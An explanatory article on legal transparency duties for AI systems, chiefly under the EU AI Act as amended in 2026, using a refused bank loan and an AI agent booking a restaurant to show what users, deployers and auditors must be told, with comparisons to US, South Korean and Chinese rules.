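# Transparency duties for AI systems: what users must be told and what auditors must be able to examine

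## Who owes transparency about AI, to whom, and about what?

Transparency duties for artificial intelligence legally require those who build or use an AI system to give other people information about it. The recipient may be a member of the public who would not otherwise know that software influenced how an office treated them, a company that bought the system, or an inspector with the power to demand the files. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the heaviest duties by a year or more. Older transparency duties in credit law and data protection law still apply alongside the Act.

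### The parties to a refused loan

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank uses a scoring model it bought from a software vendor, which trained the model on records of past loans. The model estimates the applicant's chance of default from twenty facts, such as income, existing debts and years at their current address. A loan officer sees the score and a recommendation, and rejects the application.

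Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, the vendor is the provider, which means whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The bank is the deployer, an organisation using the system under its own authority. (Someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.) The roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold both. If the bank had built the model for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. Some vendors build their product on another company's general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and be built into other systems. Such a vendor is a downstream provider, and it depends on the model's developer for information much as the bank depends on the vendor.

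The loan applicant is an affected person, someone an AI system helps make a decision about, and may never use the software. The loan officer is an end user, who works with it directly. The Act originally defined 68 terms, and the 2026 amendments added two for company sizes, but it defines neither "affected person" nor "end user".

These people need to know different things. The applicant needs to know whether a model played a part, which facts counted against the application and whether those facts were right, because the applicant can correct or contest them. The model's design is of little use to the applicant. The loan officer has to judge when to overrule the score, so needs to know which applicants it fits badly (such as people with income from abroad or very little credit history) and how large its errors tend to be. An auditor, who is independent of both companies and examines the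 system against stated criteria, needs the model itself or a way to query it, along with enough data and records of past decisions to repeat the vendor's tests and run new ones. A regulator needs the same material, but first needs to know that the system exists and which company is responsible for it.

The bank probably can't escape the strictest rules by pointing out that a human made the decision. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and in the copy of that list at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the only exception for credit is for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises them as saying that a tool that merely points an official to relevant data may count as preparatory and fall outside the class, but one that gives a specific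 recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and stays within it. The score on the loan officer's screen is a specific evaluation.

### Involvement, ability and reasons

People use the word "transparency" for different kinds of disclosure. The simplest is a statement that AI is involved. A capability disclosure describes how well the system performs across many cases, under what conditions, and where it fails. An explanation, in the sense that matters to the applicant, gives the reasons for the system's output in a single case.

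None of these disclosures can replace another. Suppose the vendor reports an AUC of 0.80, which means that if one picks at random a past borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model gives the defaulter the higher risk in 80% of such pairs. The bank can use that figure to compare products, but the applicant can't learn from it why they were refused or whether their own score was sound, because it measures only how well the model ranks past borrowers against one another. If the bank correctly explains that a short stay at the current address decided the result, the applicant knows the reason but not whether length of residence predicts anything or whether the model is any good. A bare notice that AI was involved provides neither the reason for the refusal nor evidence of the model's quality, but an applicant who never receives one has little cause to ask for either.

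The provider also chooses the standard for its capability disclosures. The European Commission's copy of the definitions describes "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose as whatever use the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation (the detailed file on design, data and testing that a provider keeps for authorities). If the provider specifies personal loans, the model's record on small-business loans doesn't count toward its performance in this sense, however poor that record is. The draft guidelines discourage providers from keeping the intended purpose vague. According to Mayer Brown, they treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

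Article 50 of the Act mainly requires notice that AI is involved, particularly for chatbots and synthetic media, while requirements to explain individual decisions come from data protection law, credit law and a separate article of the Act.

### Publication, contract and confidential access

A provider can publish information about an AI system, share it through a commercial relationship, or disclose it in confidence, and the route largely determines how detailed the information can be. Published accounts tend to be the least detailed because competitors and people hoping to cheat the system can read them too. The provider gives the deployer instructions for use, which explain what the system is for and how to use it properly, so the bank receives them and the applicant generally does not. The technical documentation stays with the provider until an authority asks for it.

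For borderline systems, the Act combines public disclosure with confidential access by authorities. A provider may conclude that its product is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it falls in a listed area. The provider must still register the product in an EU database, where outsiders can learn that it exists. The European Union's amending regulation shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. The provider must also write down its assessment, which national authorities can request but outsiders cannot read.

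For the loan, the amended Article 77 matters more. A national equality body that suspects the scoring model disadvantages women may request any documentation kept under the Act that it needs for its mandate. It makes the request through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act, which must obtain the documents from the vendor or the bank where necessary, without undue delay. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm, can order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, but it has exclusive authority mostly over AI that a company has built on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, and AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities remain responsible for ordinary credit models, and the law firm Cobalt notes that they also still supervise AI systems provided by financial institutions.

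This arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that the applicant is at the end of a chain of contracts, and after a refusal has no loan contract at all. The bank can pass on only what it obtained from the vendor. If the vendor never told the bank how the model arrives at a score, the loan officer's explanation will be a guess. The second is that confidential access protects the public only if somebody uses it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after the amendments appeared in July 2026, only a limited number, including Italy and Ireland, had notified the Commission of their contact points.

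### Why a system is opaque, and what disclosure can cure

How much disclosure helps depends on why the system is opaque. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of the models.

Secrecy is the only obstacle to transparency that disclosure removes directly. The vendor withholds the model's workings because a rival could copy them, and the bank may welcome this because applicants who knew how the model worked could game it. If people learn that closing two credit cards raises their score, they will close them without becoming more likely to repay. This is a real drawback of publishing the workings, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who is bound to confidentiality and is not applying for a loan.

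More documents don't help people who can't understand them. An applicant who can't read source code learns nothing from being given it. The remedies are training, plainer language, or an expert who reads on the person's behalf, and the need for such experts is a large part of the case for auditors. The AI Act contains a training duty that covers people like the loan officer, but the legislature weakened it in 2026. Providers and deployers formerly had to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the duty was relaxed because a strict one did not suit every kind of company and was a burden on small ones. A bank can now comply even if its loan officers cannot interpret the score.

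Complexity defeats experts too, and a little arithmetic shows why. In an old-fashioned scorecard the score is a sum,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

where each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is a fixed weight and b is a starting value. Each product is that fact's contribution, and the reasons for a refusal are the terms that did the most damage. A model with more freedom can let the facts interact, so that debt weighs more heavily when income is irregular, and less when the applicant owns a home. Twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that might interact in this way. The contribution of debt is then no longer a single number that one can look up, since it depends on everything else in the file. Burrell's point was that the mathematics of such models does not match the way people reason, and full publication leaves that mismatch where it is. The vendor could hand over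 every parameter, truthfully and completely, and the applicant would still lack a reason.

A method that approximates the model's behaviour in simpler terms can help, though the approximation may be wrong. Choosing a simpler model can also help, so complexity is partly the buyer's choice. Vendors can also use complexity as an excuse. When a vendor tells the bank that nobody can explain the score, the vendor may just prefer not to explain it, and only someone with access to the model can tell which is true.

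### From credit notices to the AI Act

Duties to give reasons are half a century old. The U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* entitled people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons, with effect from March 1977. According to the Senate report on the bill, quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve periodical Consumer Compliance Outlook, creditors who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and applicants would learn where their credit fell short, for instance through a recent change of job. Congress did not make lenders publish their credit standards, but it left those standards open to discovery in legal proceedings, so a court could see more than the applicant. European data protection law extended the idea beyond credit. The EU's 1995 directive gave people a right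 to learn the logic involved in automated decisions about them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires meaningful information about that logic. Those duties fall on whoever decides how to use the personal data, which in the loan case means the bank. The AI Act's main addition was to put duties on the vendor as well, as product safety law does.

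The Act applies in stages, and amendments changed the schedule in 2026. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many national authorities were not in place. The amendments took effect six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except those for older systems and models, which come from the amending regulation and the Future of Privacy Forum.

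| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties; enforcement of the general-purpose model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
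| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses (Annex III), such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Mayer Brown points out that the Commission can impose fines to enforce the general-purpose model duties. The marking deadline for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 passed only days ago. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for missing it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August had no grace period.

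Little of this helps the refused applicant yet. Article 50 does not cover a scoring model that the applicant never interacts with and that generates no content, and the high-risk duties do not apply for another year. The GDPR applies in the meantime, since the amended Act expressly leaves it intact.

The applicant's position may not change in December 2027 either. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards (the ban on certain practices applies regardless). The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model was lawfully sold or put into service. If the vendor sells its scoring model to a single bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to others for years without taking on the new duties. Lenders refit such models to new data from time to time, and it is unsettled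 whether a refit is a significant design change; Cobalt observes that the regulation does not clarify what would count. Someone refused a loan in 2029 could well have been scored by a model that the Act's transparency rules have never covered.

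## When must people be told that they are dealing with AI?

If the bank takes loan applications through a chatbot, Article 50 of the AI Act covers the chatbot, regardless of its age, but not the scoring model that turned down the loan. According to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, in the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't apply to these duties.

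Article 50 imposes four duties, two on providers and two on deployers.

| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | The system is meant to interact directly with people | AI is obvious; systems authorised by law for fighting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | The system generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | Standard editing; insubstantial changes to the input; systems authorised by law for fighting crime |
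| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | People are exposed to such a system | Systems the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | Realistic content that could pass as authentic; text informing the public on matters of public interest | Uses authorised by law for fighting crime; text under human review and editorial responsibility. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a lighter disclosure |

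Someone who posts a deepfake on social media for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label it, because private users aren't deployers. The company that made the tool must still mark the file. Article 50 also applies to open-source systems and to providers outside the EU that sell in the EU.

Most of the practical detail comes from the guidelines, which the Commission published on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. That day it approved only the content of a draft. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no date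 of formal adoption. It offers all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. The Commission has probably adopted the guidelines formally, but the page doesn't quite confirm it. This matters little because the guidelines are non-binding either way, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

### What counts as an interactive system

The chatbot duty applies only to systems that meet all four of the European Commission's criteria. The system must be an AI system as the Act defines it, which excludes a traditional out-of-office email. It must be intended to interact, meaning information or actions can pass in both directions. The interaction must be direct, typically in near real time and without a human intermediary. Finally, the interaction must be with a natural person, whether a consumer or a professional.

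A chatbot on a bank's website meets all four conditions. A facial-recognition gate doesn't, because it only collects data. Neither does a scoring model if the loan officer can read its output but can't converse with it. A single prompt followed by a single reply can count as an interaction, but the Commission lists single-turn route planners among the systems outside the duty, presumably because they lack the "genuine conversational or responsive character" that it also asks for. The provider of a tool that answers one cooking question at a time would have trouble telling whether the duty applies.

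The duty covers only direct interaction with AI, which leaves a larger gap. If a bank employee sends replies drafted by an AI tool, the bank doesn't have to tell the customer, even when the tool wrote nearly every word. The Commission has tried to prevent abuse of this gap. The duty doesn't disappear just because a human could step in, and a service that mixes human and AI replies must disclose the AI ones unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. The guidelines don't specify how careful that review must be, and an employee who approves a draft every minute may not read each one closely.

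Only the provider has this duty. A vendor that licenses a chatbot to banks must build the notice into the product, and a bank must do so only if it is itself the provider.

### When AI is "obvious"

A provider can leave the notice out if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission reads this standard in line with the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first identifies everyone the system is reasonably likely to interact with, a group that can be much wider than the target market. It then judges how well informed and attentive an average member of that group is in the circumstances. The exception applies only if that person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI.

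Whether the exception applies depends mostly on who can use the system. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a diagnostic tool for trained health professionals or a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but a help-desk chatbot does not. The provider can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and that public includes children, elderly people or others to whom the AI would be less obvious. Widespread awareness of chatbots doesn't change this, because people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

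This reading is strict, arguably stricter than the statute. The Act sets the standard by one reasonably well-informed person, while the guidelines allow it to be set by the most vulnerable members of a mixed audience. The maker of a famous chatbot could plausibly argue in court that nobody opens its app expecting a human. The Commission replies that the exception should be narrow because it takes a protection away from people. It concedes that notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message because it is everywhere. Still, erring toward notice seems sensible, because an unnecessary line of text barely burdens a user, while a missing one can leave someone confiding in software they take for a person.

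### What the notice must look like

Providers may choose the form of the notice, provided it is clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings, accessible, and delivered no later than the first interaction. The European Commission rejects several forms when a provider uses them alone:

- a disclosure in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a watermark or metadata that users cannot perceive;
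- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a humanlike figure that may mislead;
- a blanket statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which doesn't identify the interaction concerned;
- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

A distinctive tone at the start of a phone call isn't enough by itself either. A plain sentence, shown beside the input box or spoken at the start of the call, would be enough.

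One prominent notice at the start of a session is usually sufficient. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as when users are children or elderly, when someone may be in emotional distress, or when people may grow attached to an AI companion. It also lists financial, legal and health advice, insurance and complaints handling, so a bank's chatbot that advises on loans may well need reminders. The guidelines don't specify how often reminders should appear. Whatever the setting, the system must also disclose that it is AI when a person asks, or when the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

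### An agent that phones a restaurant

AI agents carry out tasks such as booking and buying on someone's behalf, so they contact people who never chose to use them. Suppose Clara asks an agent to book a table, and it calls the restaurant in a natural-sounding voice. The company that markets the agent is the provider, and it owes a notice to the waiter who answers. The call is a direct, two-way exchange with a natural person, even though the waiter is acting for a business. It isn't obvious that the caller is an AI, because the voice sounds human and almost anyone might answer a phone. Clara is using the agent privately, so she isn't a deployer and owes the waiter nothing under Article 50.

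An AI agent phoning a restaurant could open with "Hello, I'm an AI system calling for Clara Weber, who would like to book a table." The European Commission wants agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. "Hello, I'm Clara Weber's assistant" would not be enough, because the waiter could assume the caller is human. If the waiter passes the phone to the manager, the agent should identify itself again, since this is the manager's first interaction with it.

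The restaurant might also use an AI system to answer its phone. No notice is needed while two AI systems are talking to each other, but a person could join the call at any moment. Because the provider can't know in advance whether a person will answer, it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also remind Clara that it is an AI at key steps, such as when she authorises the booking and when it reports back, including when it has relied on information from the restaurant's AI.

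The agent's voice is synthetic audio, so the marking duty also applies. The Commission exempts real-time output that nobody records or stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows that it is AI. If a restaurant records its calls, the exemption would not cover the agent's voice.

The rule that an agent must name the person behind it has a weak legal basis. The Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires only that people learn "that they are interacting with an AI system". The Commission added the rest, reasoning that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences. This is a good reason, because a restaurant that knows only that software booked a table for eight has nobody to call if the party doesn't turn up. But a court could still decide that Article 50 of the Act doesn't require this. The guidelines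 also don't specify how fully the agent must identify Clara, who may not want to give her full name to every business it calls.

### What the notice leaves out

According to the European Commission, the chatbot duty exists so that people can make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much and calibrate their trust. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants. However, the required notice has to convey only that the other party is artificial.

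Suppose two banks have chatbots that answer questions about repaying a loan early, and one is right 98% of the time and the other 70%. Both display the same notice that the customer is dealing with AI, and both comply with the rule. A customer who relies on the notice would treat the two chatbots alike, and so would trust at least one of them too much or too little. The notice may raise or lower people's trust in AI generally, which experiments would have to test, but it doesn't help them tell a good system from a bad one. The Commission comes close to asking for more when it objects that "this system uses LLMs" doesn't explain the system's function or its implications for the user. But in its paragraph on what a notice must contain, it requires only disclosure of the system's artificial nature.

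The notice is better suited to Article 50's other aims, which include reducing impersonation and fraud. Someone who believes they are talking to a bank employee may assume that this person remembers last week's conversation or can be held to a promise. Telling them that they are talking to an AI removes the basis for those assumptions, even without an accuracy figure. Consumer law may also require the seller of an AI companion or virtual coaching service to disclose the AI as a main characteristic of the service before a customer signs up, even if the use of AI is obvious.

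### Marking, labels and biometric systems

Providers of generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks on their output and provide a way to detect them. Source code, exchanges between machines and very short outputs need no mark. Deployers who publish a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear, because the machine-readable mark isn't enough. Under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake can show something that doesn't exist but could, such as a realistic invented politician. AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter such as politics or health. Even then, it needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance, beyond a spellcheck, and someone takes legal responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out methods for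 marking and labelling but doesn't cover chatbot notices. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, the code generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking and deployers to label deepfakes and certain text. Supervisors will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show that their own methods work and can expect more questions.

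The duty for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation protects people who may not notice that a system is observing them. A museum that uses cameras to sort visitors into age groups could comply with a visible sign at each entrance to the room. It must also inform people if it runs the analysis later on stored footage. The sign needn't give the purpose, but data protection law separately requires the museum to disclose it. A sign also doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. For example, the Act generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even if people are told about it.

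### Fines and enforcement

Breaching any of the four duties, including the duty to mark output, carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission notes that for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A small company with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000, and a group with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million.

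National authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement as they do elsewhere in the Act. The AI Office handles complaints about a model developer's own chatbot, while the national authority usually handles those about a shop's chatbot built on a licensed model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive role, including AI for law enforcement, border management and the courts. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority.

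These powers have existed only since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The Commission's public pages on Article 50 mention no fines or investigations so far. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because most cases would come from national authorities and many member states were late in setting theirs up.

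### Notices in the United States, South Korea and China

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours of continued use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The EU guidelines leave this interval open. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, while Article 50 requires no such statement about a product's limits. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas Article 50 itself leaves them to complain to an authority.

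New York's AI companion law (Article 47 of its General Business Law), in force since November 2025, requires notices telling all users, including adults, that they are dealing with AI. Users must get a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

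Except for companion chatbots, California's rules are patchier than the EU's. Its 2018 bot law prohibits misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Clara's agent would fall outside the law because it uses the telephone and is not meant to deceive people for either purpose. But in health care, California goes further than Article 50. Under Assembly Bill 3030, a clinic that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

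South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies more broadly. Article 31 requires businesses that offer products or services based on generative or "high-impact" AI to tell users so in advance. The rule can cover a tool that only produces a report, even if users never converse with it. The maximum fine is comparatively small, at 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

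China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require labels that people can perceive on the output of several kinds of service, including those that simulate human conversation, along with hidden labels in the file data. They also impose duties on parties that Article 50 does not cover. Private individuals must declare any AI-generated content they post, and platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn viewers, whereas the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed draft rules under which AI companions would show a pop-up urging users to pause after two hours of continuous use. China's rules on audio labels are more lenient than the EU's. They allow a short rhythm instead of spoken words, and a voice assistant that used only the rhythm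 would not meet the EU's standard.

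## What must deployers and consumers be told about what a system can and cannot do?

A bank's chatbot can tell users it is an AI and still give wrong answers 30% of the time. Other rules require disclosure of how well a system works, and the most detailed is Article 13 of the AI Act. It covers only high-risk systems, will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, and requires that information be given to the deployer. In the loan case, the vendor will have to tell the bank what the scoring model can and cannot do, but Article 13 does not give the applicant a right to that information. Consumers who buy or use ordinary AI products mostly depend on the law against misleading claims.

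### What Article 13 requires

The text in the European Commission's *Article 13* begins with a duty about design. The provider must build the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, which means that a good manual can't make up for an unintelligible product. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must include at least:

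- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, with the accuracy metrics and any foreseeable circumstances that could change these levels;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
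- where applicable, any features that help explain an output, and information for interpreting it;
- when appropriate, performance for particular people or groups;
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data;
- any changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements);
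- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources needed, the expected lifetime, and the maintenance and updates, including how often they are due;
- where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

The list is long, but it doesn't specify any metric or set a minimum. A vendor could truthfully report a poor result and still comply with Article 13, although Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The qualifiers also give vendors room to omit information. A vendor might say that reporting performance by ethnic group isn't "appropriate" because it holds no data on applicants' ethnic origin, and the bank would find this hard to dispute.

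Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions, so if the instructions exclude business loans and the bank scores a bakery anyway, the bank is at fault. This gives vendors a reason to state limits precisely, but also to pile up warnings that protect them and help nobody else. A 200-page manual might be complete, but it wouldn't be concise, and few loan officers would read it.

### A specimen for the loan-scoring model

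The table gives examples, with invented figures, of what the vendor might write. The sentences in the middle column would probably satisfy the article, while those in the right column are too vague.

| Item | Probably specific enough | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "The model estimates the chance that an adult applying for a personal loan of €1,000 to €50,000 will fall 90 days behind within a year. Do not use it for business loans." | "The model supports smarter lending." |
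| Accuracy | "On 40,000 loans from 2025 that we did not use for training, the AUC was 0.80. At the recommended cut-off, the model flagged 63% of borrowers who defaulted and 20% of those who repaid. Expect worse results in a recession, because the training data include none." | "The model offers industry-leading accuracy." |
| Circumstances of risk | "A short stay at the current address counts against applicants, so the model may overstate the risk of recent migrants." | "Users should consider ethical implications." |
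| Particular groups | "For applicants with less than two years of credit history, the AUC was 0.66." | "Performance may vary between groups." |
| Interpreting the output | "A flag does not mean that default is likely. In the test, 14% of flagged borrowers defaulted." | "Qualified staff should interpret the results." |
| Human oversight | "An officer must review every flagged applicant with a short credit history, and can overrule any flag." | "A human stays in the loop." |
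| Maintenance | "Compare predicted with actual defaults every quarter. We refit the model each January." | "We update the model regularly." |
| Logs | "For each application, the system records the inputs, model version, flag and any override. Export them from the Records menu." | "The system logs activity for security." |

The sentence about interpretation may matter most to the loan officer. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 borrowers in the test defaulted. The model flagged 63% of them (1,260) and 20% of the 38,000 who repaid (7,600). So only 1,260 of the 8,860 flagged borrowers, about 14%, defaulted. An officer who knew only the AUC could easily mistake a flag for a prediction of default.

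Even the specific sentences may be incomplete. The vendor tested the model on people who had received loans, so it may work less well for the kind of applicant that banks used to refuse, and the vendor should include this limitation in the instructions.

The vendor is better placed than the reader to explain what an output does not imply. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proposed that providers do this for explanations, using a short card for each. Their example for a refused loan advises the applicant to save at least 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. They derived these statements from a decision tree, a simple kind of model, trained on old German credit data. A vendor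 with a more complex model might be unable to promise as much, and a bank would also want to know that before buying.

### Who gets to read the instructions

Under Article 26, the bank must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to hand over the vendor's instructions. A persistent applicant might find them in the public EU database, because Annex VIII of the Act, in its original form, requires providers to enter electronic instructions there for most listed high-risk systems. But the instructions would describe the vendor's product in general, and much of what the applicant wants to know depends on how the bank used the score.

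### Questions that neither company can answer alone

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines transparency at a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, which interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The paper defines a system as transparent to a particular person to the extent that it can answer the questions that person legitimately has. The researchers interviewed staff at the municipality and the provider for more than ten hours in total and mapped where each piece of information arose and who could see it. They then rated whether candidates, recruiters, hiring managers, HR managers and people assessing appeals could answer the questions that came with their roles.

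Two gaps affected many of the answers. First, the provider sent a minority of candidates' answers to human evaluators instead of scoring them automatically. Its documentation described how it selected these candidates, but the results didn't identify them. The same score could mean different things, because the software scored each answer separately while human evaluators took earlier answers into account. Second, recruiters and hiring managers at the municipality chose the shortlist in meetings without formally recording their reasons.

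Brännström and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical appeal. A rejected candidate gave hostile answers to two questions and scored zero on them, then answered the rest competently but still got low marks. The person assessing the appeal can see every question, answer and score, but not whether a human or the software did the scoring. Irritation at the hostile answers might explain the low marks if a human gave them, but if the software did, something else must be wrong. Neither organisation can explain the rejection alone, because only the provider can say who did the scoring and only the municipality can say how much the marks counted in the shortlisting meeting. Even the municipality may not know without a record.

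The answers also depended on how the municipality would use the tool. If the tool only collected applications and checked mandatory requirements, recruiters could still verify that candidates were treated consistently. If its scores replaced the recruiters' own initial scoring, recruiters could check the design of the process but only part of what had happened in practice. If it rejected low-ranked candidates without a meeting, recruiters could verify neither the design nor what had happened in practice for those candidates. The provider's product is the same in all three cases, so its instructions for use could also be the same.

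AI made some matters worse, but it helped people assessing appeals check whether recruiters had followed the proper procedure. Before the tool arrived, they couldn't establish this from the records. Once its scores were part of the process, they partly could, presumably because software leaves more of a record than an informal meeting does.

The study covers one municipality and one product, and the researchers chose the questions and rated the answers themselves. Brännström also co-owns the firm that was paid to carry out the underlying assessment, though not for the research. Still, the parties acted on both gaps. The municipality introduced records for informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

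Deployers can also lack information because the provider never received it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a model case, a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The system's provider is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The deployer then receives incomplete instructions even if the provider acts in good faith.

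### What protects consumers instead

Most AI products that consumers use, such as writing assistants, are not high-risk and come with no Article 13 instructions. In the United States, consumers can rely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices but does not impose a general duty to disclose. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in a personal capacity that a lack of transparency becomes a consumer protection problem only when a false statement or an omission misleads people who are acting reasonably. He argued that drivers don't need to know how their engines work. A company must therefore be able to support any claims it makes about accuracy, but it takes much less legal risk if it makes none.

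The clearest case is Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, so it would mistake roughly 47 of every 100 such texts for human writing.

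The sources disagree about who ran that test. The FTC press release calls it independent, but Mufarrige says the complaint describes internal testing. If the test was internal, Workado had the poor result in its own files, which matters for judging the company. Who ran the test matters less for liability, because a company must have adequate evidence for an accuracy claim when it makes the claim.

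The order, now final, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. Most of the order lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Workado has to publish something like a small part of the instructions that Article 13 requires, but only because the FTC challenged one of its claims.

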